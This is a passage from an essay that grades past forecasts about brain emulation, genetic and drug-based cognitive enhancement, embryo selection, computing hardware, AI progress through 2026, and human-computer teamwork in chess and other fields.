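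Merkle forecast a complete analysis of the brain's connections by 2019. Researchers had not yet published a complete map of even a fly's brain by then, so the forecast is false. A more generous reading extends the deadline to 2029, which would make the forecast "not yet due", with three years left and about a millionth of one human brain mapped. The forecast of a map for under $1 billion is false on any reading. It depended on someone funding the project, which nobody did, but the equipment and software could not have produced the map for that money in 2009 and still can't in 2026.

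In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a robot surgeon that copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer one layer at a time, checking that each simulated layer behaves like the original before removing the original tissue. Nothing like this exists, but the forecast cannot have failed because Moravec did not say when it would happen.

Kurzweil's forecast of "significant progress" is too vague to grade, because it could mean explaining a few circuits or explaining how people think. By 2019 neuroscientists had used electron microscopy to work out how the wiring of the retina helps certain cells respond to movement in only one direction. They had therefore recovered a method from a scan, but they had no comparable account of memory or reasoning.

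The forecast for 2020 to 2025 is clearer. Kurzweil named resolution, speed and bandwidth as the three requirements for scanning an entire human brain. MRI could already cover the whole brain in 1999, so he must have meant a scan with much finer detail. Electron microscopes have the resolution, but only on dead tissue, and they are far too slow, as the 240,000 microscope-years show. The images from one brain would exceed a zettabyte, which no laboratory could have handled in 2025. I grade the forecast "weakly false" because only one of the three requirements was met. Even that is lenient, since electron microscopes could already resolve a synapse when Kurzweil made the forecast.

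The remaining forecasts have at least three years to run. Schons expects good emulations of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years and, on optimistic assumptions, a first human emulation by the late 2040s, though he says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists helped to write the State of Brain Emulation report, also said in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 goes further than either of these, because it involves copying a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not have any particular person's memories.

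## Drugs, genes and embryo selection, 1999 to 2026

A drug or an altered gene could in principle improve a brain that nobody fully understands, without the surgery that implants require or the brain map that emulation requires. In September 1999, a few months after Kurzweil's book came out, work at a Princeton University laboratory made such improvements seem close.

### The mice that remembered more

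According to Hebb's rule, proposed in 1949, learning strengthens the synapses between neurons that are active at the same time. A protein called the NMDA receptor detects this coincidence by opening only when the sending neuron has released its chemical signal while the receiving neuron is already active. Young animals have more of a receptor component called NR2B, which keeps the receptor open longer, and older animals have more of another called NR2A.

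In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, Tang and colleagues (1999) described mice bred to make extra NR2B in the forebrain. The mice's synapses strengthened more readily when stimulated, and the mice did better on tests of learning and memory. According to Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice*, they remembered objects for longer than normal mice, and the team named the strain Doogie after a teenage genius on television. A news report on the website of IATP, an American policy institute, adds that the mice kept the advantage into adulthood and passed it on to their offspring. Joe Tsien, who led the work, said in the same report that it pointed to the possibility that improving memory "or even IQ is feasible through genetic means".

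This understandably encouraged people who hoped for human enhancement. The team had changed one gene, chosen because in theory it should matter, and people have a very similar gene. On the day of publication, Clark (1999) wrote in *Doogie Mice*, a post to the Extropians mailing list for people who wanted technology to overcome human limits, that the strain had beaten all others on six standard tests.

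Remembering a plastic container or a mild shock is only a small part of intelligence. The engineered mice also looked less remarkable after later work showed that ordinary mice improved on the same kinds of test when they lived with toys and running wheels. In 2001, researchers reported that the engineered mice responded more strongly to lasting pain. Scientific American had mentioned dementia treatments as a possible benefit, but memantine, the main dementia drug that acts on NMDA receptors, partly blocks them.

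### Thousands of small effects

In the 1990s nobody knew how many genes influenced human intelligence, so it was reasonable to look for a few important ones. Researchers picked genes that seemed relevant and compared the test scores of people with different versions. Chabris and colleagues (2012) rechecked 12 of the reported links in three large samples. They ran 32 tests and got one positive result, though they had expected 10 to 15 if the links were real.

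Genome-wide association studies replaced this search. Researchers read hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs, and check at each place whether people with one version score slightly higher on average. With so many comparisons, some will look positive by chance, so researchers require very strong evidence and need huge samples to get it. Savage and colleagues (2018) studied about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence. The same year, Lee and colleagues studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants linked to years of schooling. A typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of schooling per copy.

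Editing ten common variants in an average embryo would add about three IQ points. This estimate assumes that each variant explains 0.02 per cent of the variation in test scores, which is typical of those Savage and colleagues could detect, and that half of all chromosomes carry the good version. Each good copy is then worth about 0.3 points. An average embryo already has one of the two possible good copies at each site, so editing would add one more.

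Even this is too optimistic, because the variants found in these studies often have no effect themselves and merely lie near the ones that do. Editing them would achieve nothing. Some of the apparent effects also come from the home environment. Parents pass on their genes and also choose the books, schools and neighbourhood, so a variant can be associated with higher scores without itself affecting the child's brain. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem because they grow up with the same parents.

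Researchers can still add up the small effects into a polygenic score, which counts a person's copies of each variant, weighted by its estimated effect. The score is of little help for editing an embryo, but it can rank existing embryos.

### What the drugs do

None of the forecasters covered here predicted when a drug would make healthy people cleverer. The likely candidates were already on sale by 1999. Doctors had prescribed methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, for decades, and US regulators had approved modafinil for the sleep disorder narcolepsy in December 1998.

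*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy people who had slept normally. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. Modafinil would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 55 per cent of it, and methylphenidate to ahead of about 58 per cent. Methylphenidate had larger effects on recall and sustained attention, improving each by just over 0.4 standard deviations. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials, put modafinil's overall effect at 0.10.

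Most of these experiments used short laboratory tests. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, which is closer to a hard decision at work. Given items with different weights and values, a person has to pack the most valuable selection that stays under a weight limit. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the person needs a good strategy as well as concentration. The trial had 40 healthy participants, according to the University of Melbourne's *‘Smart’ drugs can decrease productivity in people without ADHD, new study shows*, and neither they nor the staff knew who had taken methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo.

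On the drugs, participants worked longer and tried more moves, but packed less valuable knapsacks. Their chance of finding the best solution, about 50 per cent, did not fall significantly. HealthDay's *"Smart drugs" meant to enhance brain performance* (2023) reports that people took around 50 per cent longer on methylphenidate than on the placebo. Bowman and colleagues found that the moves became more random, and that people who did better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

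A trial of single doses in forty people cannot settle how the drugs affect a working life, but its findings fit the pooled results fairly well. If a drug mainly makes people try harder for longer, it should help with a dull task that needs attention and do little for one that needs a good plan. The extra effort may also explain why users are often convinced that the drugs work, since they can feel it.

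### Editing embryos

CRISPR, which researchers turned into an editing tool in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with it. His target was CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people are born without one stretch of the gene and resist the virus. The twins had changes different from that natural deletion, which nobody had tested in people, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene. A third edited child was born the next year.

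Some commentators wondered whether the edit might also affect the girls' minds, because mice without CCR5 learn and remember better than other mice. Nobody has shown this effect in healthy people, and the similarity to the Doogie mice is a reason for caution.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. In 2021 China made implanting an edited human embryo a crime. Baylis and colleagues (2020) counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress barred the FDA in 2015 from considering any application for such a pregnancy, and later budgets renewed the ban.

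Private companies have entered the field anyway. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025 to study whether editing embryos can be made safe. In September 2026, Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that Cathy Tie's company Origin Genomics is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes in New York. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, described research in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. A change made at that stage can pass to every cell in the body, while a later edit may reach only some cells and leave the child with a mixture of edited and unedited cells.

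Both companies talk about disease, where correcting a single gene can make an enormous difference. Intelligence would need far more edits, and each edit adds risk. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, a hundred edits would have a 63 per cent chance of causing it at least once. Editing for intelligence needs much better knowledge of which variants matter and a tool that almost never makes mistakes, and neither existed in 2026.

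### Choosing the best of ten

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos without changing their DNA. Clinics doing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have been able to test embryos for missing chromosomes and single disease-causing mutations for more than two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. The tests need only a few cells from each embryo, and clinics can use the same cells to calculate a polygenic score for intelligence.

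The expected gain in IQ points from picking the embryo with the highest score, compared with picking one at random, is:

**gain = E × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)**

R² is the share of the population's variation in test scores that the polygenic score explains, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula halves R² because about half of the variation in polygenic scores lies between families, and a couple can choose only among their own embryos. E is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. For ten embryos, E is 1.54.

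For a polygenic score that explains 4 per cent of the differences, the calculation starts with the square root of 0.02, which is 0.141. Multiplying that by 15 gives 2.1 points, and multiplying the result by 1.54 gives 3.3 points.

| Embryos | E | Gain if the score explains 4% | Gain if it explains 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 points | 5.4 points |
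| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 points | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.0 points | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 points | 11.6 points |

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time, in line with the 4 per cent column for five embryos. They also stressed that the gain rises very slowly with the number of embryos, and faster with a better polygenic score. If researchers learn to grow human eggs from stem cells, as they have done with mice, a couple could have a hundred embryos, but choosing from a hundred rather than ten would raise the expected gain by only about 60 per cent.

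Averages also don't show how often the choice goes wrong. Karavani and colleagues checked their method on height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest polygenic score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

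The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Many embryos don't implant, and many patients have fewer than five usable ones. A couple with ten embryos who had to use the second best would gain about 4.6 points instead of 7.1, even with the better polygenic score.

### The firms and their critics

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, launched its embryo service in June 2025 under the slogan "Have your best baby". Its customers can compare embryos by predicted intelligence and height as well as disease risk. A competitor, Herasight, followed within weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* estimated that selecting embryos with Herasight's predictor could add 6 to 9 IQ points, and reported that the company had accused Nucleus of publishing unreliable predictions. The post also argued that such screening should work in theory because embryo testing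 and polygenic scores are well established.

In September 2026 Nucleus presented a new model that uses about 7 million variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected difference between the best embryo and an average one, 7.2 points, is a fairer measure because parents who skip the test would not deliberately pick the worst. Nucleus tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British research database, and found that it explained about 19 per cent of the differences in cognitive scores. For 19 per cent, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points, which supports the company's arithmetic.

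The 19 per cent is harder to accept. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and put the upper limit for this kind of polygenic score at about 6 IQ points with ten embryos, which corresponds to an R² of between 13 and 14 per cent. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, since UK Biobank's reasoning test lasts two minutes and a polygenic score looks better if the analyst corrects for the errors in such a short test. Much of the data used to build these scores also comes from UK Biobank, so a trial on families from elsewhere would be more convincing.

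Even if Nucleus is right, parents are buying a modest shift in the odds. Siblings typically differ from their family's average by about 10 IQ points in either direction. With an R² of 19 per cent, the top-ranked embryo of ten still has nearly a one in four chance of scoring below what the couple could expect from a random one. With an R² of 4 per cent, the chance is nearly two in five.

On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop several advertising claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal, as The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported.

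The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further in December 2025, saying that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening at all because there is too little evidence that it is safe and effective. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* adds that most of the research has covered people of Western European ancestry, so other families have little assurance that the predictions apply to them. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects instead that the companies push parents to enter their children in a competition before birth, a complaint that would become stronger if the predictions improved.

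### A delay of eighteen years

A couple who choose an embryo in December 2026 can expect a baby in the late summer of 2027. The child will turn 18 in 2045 and may start original research some years later. Children chosen through Nucleus's service in its first months will turn 18 in about 2044.

The gain is also small compared with what the forecasters had in mind. Seven extra points would lift an average child above about 68 per cent of people, well within the normal human range. Anyone hoping to build larger gains by selecting again in each generation would have to wait about 25 years per round.

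### Grades for the biological forecasts

| Forecast | Due date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered treatments greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease (Kurzweil) | 2009 | Weakly false |
| Bioengineering adds a year to life spans every year (Kurzweil) | 2010 | False |
| Genetic engineering can improve human memory or IQ (Tsien) | None given | Cannot decide |
| Biology produces greater-than-human intelligence (one of Vinge's four routes) | 2005 to 2030 | Not yet due |
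| A genetically enhanced upper class (Silver) | 2350 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil was right that deaths from heart disease and cancer would fall. Between 1999 and 2009, the age-adjusted US death rate dropped by about 30 per cent for heart disease and 14 per cent for cancer. But most of the decline came from less smoking, better control of blood pressure and cholesterol, and conventional treatment. Bioengineered drugs such as the breast cancer antibody Herceptin helped some patients a great deal but had little effect on national death rates.

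The life span forecast missed by a wide margin. US life expectancy rose by about two years in the decade to 2010, from all causes combined.

Tsien said only that enhancement looked feasible. Nobody has tried to raise a person's intelligence by changing their genes, so his claim can't yet be judged by results. Vinge's biological route has until 2030, but it is too late to succeed through the genes of newborns, since a child conceived now would be three years old then. Success would require a drug or a treatment for adults far stronger than anything tested so far.

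The longest-range forecast came from Lee Silver, a Princeton biologist. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), he imagined that by 2350 a genetically enriched class would make up a tenth of Americans and run most of society. His scenario starts with wealthy parents paying for a genetic advantage, which embryo-selection companies have made easier to believe, but a few years of sales are not enough evidence to judge a forecast about 2350.

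## Artificial intelligence and computer assistance, 1993 to 2026

Computers improve much faster than embryo selection could improve people, so more of the forecasts about computers have reached their target dates. These forecasts cover AI and the more modest kinds of computer assistance that Vinge listed in 1993, such as networks, portable devices and chess programs.

### Matching the speed of a brain

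In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) again estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. He thought a computer could match the retina at a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) operations per second.

Moravec checked the figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running three trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This is a guess, so the check only weakly supports the estimate.

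Moravec's own figure had been rising. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹². For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this added another factor of ten.

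Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second a plausible range for matching the brain, and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but supercomputers improved so fast that they reached the highest only 16 years after the lowest. TOP500, a list published twice a year, ranks machines by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. The table shows when a machine first reached each estimate on that test.

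| Operations per second | Source of the estimate | First machine to reach it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec, 1988 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 2002 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | BlueGene/L, United States | 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | Roadrunner, United States | 2008 |
| 10¹⁶ | Top of Merkle's range | K computer, Japan | 2011 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 1999 | Tianhe-2, China | 2013 |
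| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range | Summit, United States | 2018 |

Every row falls inside Moravec's window of 2002 to 2032, so the forecast is true. It could still fail if the most pessimistic participants in the 1992 workshop were right that the computers of the day were ten billion times too slow. The fastest computers then peaked at around 10¹¹ operations per second, so the brain would perform about 10²¹, hundreds of times more than the fastest listed supercomputers. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10²¹ operations per second.

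Kurzweil set a higher target and an earlier date, predicting that by 2009 a supercomputer would match his estimate of the brain's computing capacity, 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second). The fastest machine in TOP500's *November 2009* (2009) list was Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with a measured 1.76 petaflops and a theoretical peak of 2.33. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) nevertheless called the forecast "essentially correct", because IBM was already building Sequoia, a 20-petaflop machine, and he had meant his dates to represent decades rather than exact years.

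Sequoia led TOP500's *June 2012* (2012) with a peak of 20.1 petaflops but a measured speed of 16.3. Titan, the leader in TOP500's *November 2012* (2012), measured 17.6. The forecast is therefore false, though Kurzweil was wrong by only three or four years. He was more generous to a related forecast, marking "correct" the prediction that idle computers linked over the internet would together reach the brain's capacity. Folding@home, which he described as the most powerful such network, ran at 3.9 petaflops, about a fifth of his figure for that capacity.

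### What $1,000 could buy

Kurzweil's forecast of a $1,000 computer capable of a trillion calculations per second came true by 2009. A $500 graphics card could then perform about two trillion per second at its peak, and another $500 bought the rest of the computer. The forecast came true because of the graphics processor (GPU), which does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once; the main processor was far slower.

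His forecast that a $1,000 device would match the brain in 2019 was wrong, but how wrong depends on what counts as a calculation. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 20 Series* (2018) lists Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics card at a launch price of $999, and the University of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti* gives the card's peak speeds for number formats of different sizes.

| Size of each number | Trillions of operations per second | Times slower than Kurzweil's figure |
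|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 13.4 | 1,500 |
| 16 bits | 107.6 | 190 |
| 8 bits | 215 | 93 |
| 4 bits | 430 | 46 |

A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Neural networks work surprisingly well with coarse numbers, so the lower rows deserve some weight, but they are a poor basis for measuring progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises Huang's law, a popular rule about how fast Nvidia's chips improve, for mixing 16-bit arithmetic with 4-bit arithmetic, which can do less.

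The fuller wording in Kurzweil's book, which Future and Cosmos quotes, allows $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 in 2019. Six of the Nvidia cards would have used that whole budget, leaving nothing for the rest of the computer, and would still have been 8 to 250 times too slow.

The same forecast would have been correct if Kurzweil had used Moravec's 1988 estimate of 10¹³ operations per second, because a $699 card passed that speed in March 2017. Moravec was too cautious, since he had expected that speed in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. His later forecast, 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 in the 2020s, is not yet due. The 2018 card had already met it in 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's $999 card of January 2025 reached only about 5.6 × 10¹³ in 32-bit arithmetic.

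Kurzweil was wrong mainly about the pace of progress. He wrote in his book that computers were doubling in speed every twelve months and would continue to do so. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a $999 card would reach 20 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic around 2045. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that a tenfold fall in price took about five years for the 16-bit multiply-and-add operations that neural networks use most, compared with 17 years for 32-bit operations. The 16-bit price may have fallen faster because designers were giving more of each chip to those operations.

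Grace (2015) pointed out that when human-level hardware matters also depends on how much anyone will pay for it. Moravec had assumed that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so AI would have to wait until computers as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000 each. He was wrong. Companies spent billions of dollars on computers for AI because one trained program can serve millions of users at once.

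### How the software arrived

Fast hardware needs software, and in 1999 no program could do much of what people do. Kurzweil listed tasks that computers could not yet do, including describing the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarising a film, tying shoelaces and telling a dog from a cat.

In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec argued that early AI researchers had copied only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human intuition is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He also expected programs to increasingly learn their content from examples, because programmers could not set so many values by hand.

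Deep learning works much as he expected. A neural network is in effect a huge formula whose adjustable numbers are called weights. During training, a computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. After millions of examples, the network usually does well on ones it has never seen. Researchers had known the method since the 1980s, but they lacked the data and computing power to do much with it.

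*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network with 60 million weights that learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In a contest that allowed five guesses at the main object in a picture, it was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. In a 2014 contest to tell dogs from cats, the winning program was right almost 99 per cent of the time.

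Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, so they were slow to train and tended to lose information from the beginning of a long passage. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani and colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, which processes all the words together. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from them in proportion. In "the vase fell off the shelf because it was wobbly", a trained transformer can give "shelf" a high weight when it processes "it". GPUs can do these calculations for many words at once, so developers could train on far more text.

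Language models are trained to predict the next word or piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020) reported that prediction error fell smoothly as computing power increased, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. Even reductions of this size matter, because predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning. The finding gave companies a reason to expect that a much larger model would be worth its cost. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task.

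Training on this scale requires far more computing than the parity forecasts suggest. Carlsmith cites a network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one image but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. GPT-3's training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken ten years on a computer running at Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

Moravec wrote in 1998 that big computers at a factory, perhaps with a thousand times the power of a robot's own, would process large training sets and copy the results into many smaller machines. As he predicted, developers now train a model once on large computers and then run copies of it for users, although most of the copies stay in data centres rather than going into smaller machines.

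After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to train models to work through a problem at length before replying. They also built agents, in which a model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, an independent evaluator of AI, measured the length of software tasks by how long they took skilled people. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

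### How little came from brain maps

Merkle had expected more help from neuroscience. *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* notes that brain research had already influenced computer vision and inspired the neural network approach, and suggests that it might become a dominant influence on AI design if natural systems were deeply understood. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 designers would be using methods recovered from brain scans.

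Neuroscience supplied some of the early ideas. The artificial neuron is a simplified version of the real one. The networks that succeeded with images in 2012 apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, an arrangement that goes back to recordings from the visual cortex of cats around 1960. But those experiments used single electrodes and were decades old when Merkle wrote. The transformer came from work on machine translation. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected in 1989 that real neurons had no obvious way of carrying out the method used to train artificial networks.

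In 1989 Merkle suggested that analysing brains might be faster than discovering intelligence from scratch, which turned out to be false. When researchers finished the first map of an adult fly's brain in 2024, ChatGPT had been available for nearly two years, and they had used deep learning to trace the neurons for the map. Merkle had hedged his suggestion, and it was reasonable at the time, since it was hard to foresee that training a network on enough text would give it so much common sense.

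### What AI could do by late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

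Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of variables. Solving 3-SAT means setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. A computer checked the refutation line by line, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its Claude models had found the main algorithm without human input.

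In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859.

AI has also begun to speed up its own development. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge the estimate for themselves.

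Models still make mistakes that a careful person would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, collected 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on one attempt. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly changed version of a question.

### Vinge's projects outside the skull

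Vinge gave no dates for his amplification projects, so the grades below depend on whether each one came to exist and made people more capable. The internet clearly did. It had perhaps fifteen million users in 1993 and, according to the International Telecommunication Union, about six billion by 2025. British Telecom's forecast that optical fibre would carry ten times as much by 2016 was too modest. Laboratories first sent a trillion bits per second through one fibre in 1996 and had passed 100 trillion by 2011.

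Vinge's hope that people could use computers and networks away from a desk came true with laptops, Wi-Fi and smartphones. The forecast was easy because, as he noted, the economic advantages were obvious and companies were already working on the technology.

He hoped that groupware, the software that helps people work together, would let a team act as a "combination organism", with each member's expertise kept apart from their ego. This has happened occasionally. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem. Within 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. Shared documents and chat are now routine in offices, but they often interrupt work as well as help it, so this forecast is weakly true.

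Vinge praised the artist Karl Sims, who let viewers pick their favourites among computer-generated images and had the program breed new ones from them. Image generators have made this kind of partnership between people and computers common since 2022. That year, Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made in the program Midjourney. He said he had revised his instructions at least 624 times, but the US Copyright Office refused to register the image because it judged that the program had produced too much of it.

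Vinge also wanted decision aids that both advise users and take guidance from them. A chatbot that people can correct and redirect fits this description well.

His idea of lending human intuition to problems normally left to machines succeeded in biology. Foldit, an online game released in 2008, asks players to fold a protein into its most stable shape, which means searching a space with many dimensions. In *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (2011), Khatib and colleagues reported that players took three weeks to produce a good model of a viral enzyme whose structure scientists had failed to determine for more than a decade. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 began predicting most protein shapes accurately without players, so the partnership was useful for this task for only about ten years.

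### The chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed matches in which each player could consult a computer. He played the first against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998 and drew 3–3. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

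In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines. Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer that was probably the strongest in the world, lost to people using ordinary computers. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who ran several chess programs on three computers. They were skilled at choosing which program to trust in a given position and at getting it to search more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a powerful machine.

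As Vinge had hoped, a team of people and computers could play better than any program. This advantage lasted about a decade. In a 2014 freestyle event, such teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014). In 2017 a program playing alone, under the name Zor, finished ahead of every team in another large freestyle event. That December, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess solely by playing against itself. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time, it won 28 and drew 72.

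The human partner stopped helping because a person has to know when the program is wrong to improve on its play, and this gets harder as the program's mistakes become rarer and more subtle. Suppose a program makes two bad moves in every hundred, and its partner overrules it five times. If one change corrects a mistake and the other four replace good moves with bad ones, the team makes five bad moves instead of two.

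People can still contribute a little to computer-assisted chess when they have days to think. Correspondence chess allows players to use computers, and the best players spend much of their time directing the analysis. But nearly all their games now end in draws, so the results provide very little evidence that the human makes a difference.

### Teams of people and AI

Other fields show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

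Whether combining people and AI improved accuracy depended largely on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People who knew the subject could tell when to accept the AI's answer, while people who were barely better than chance overruled it when it was right. Teams of people and AI also tended to do better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

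Those experiments used AI that is now several years old, and AI has since become more capable relative to people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's diagnostic system and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. These figures do not cover physicians working with the system, but the hotel-review result suggests that such a team might do worse than the system alone unless the physicians learned when to defer to it.

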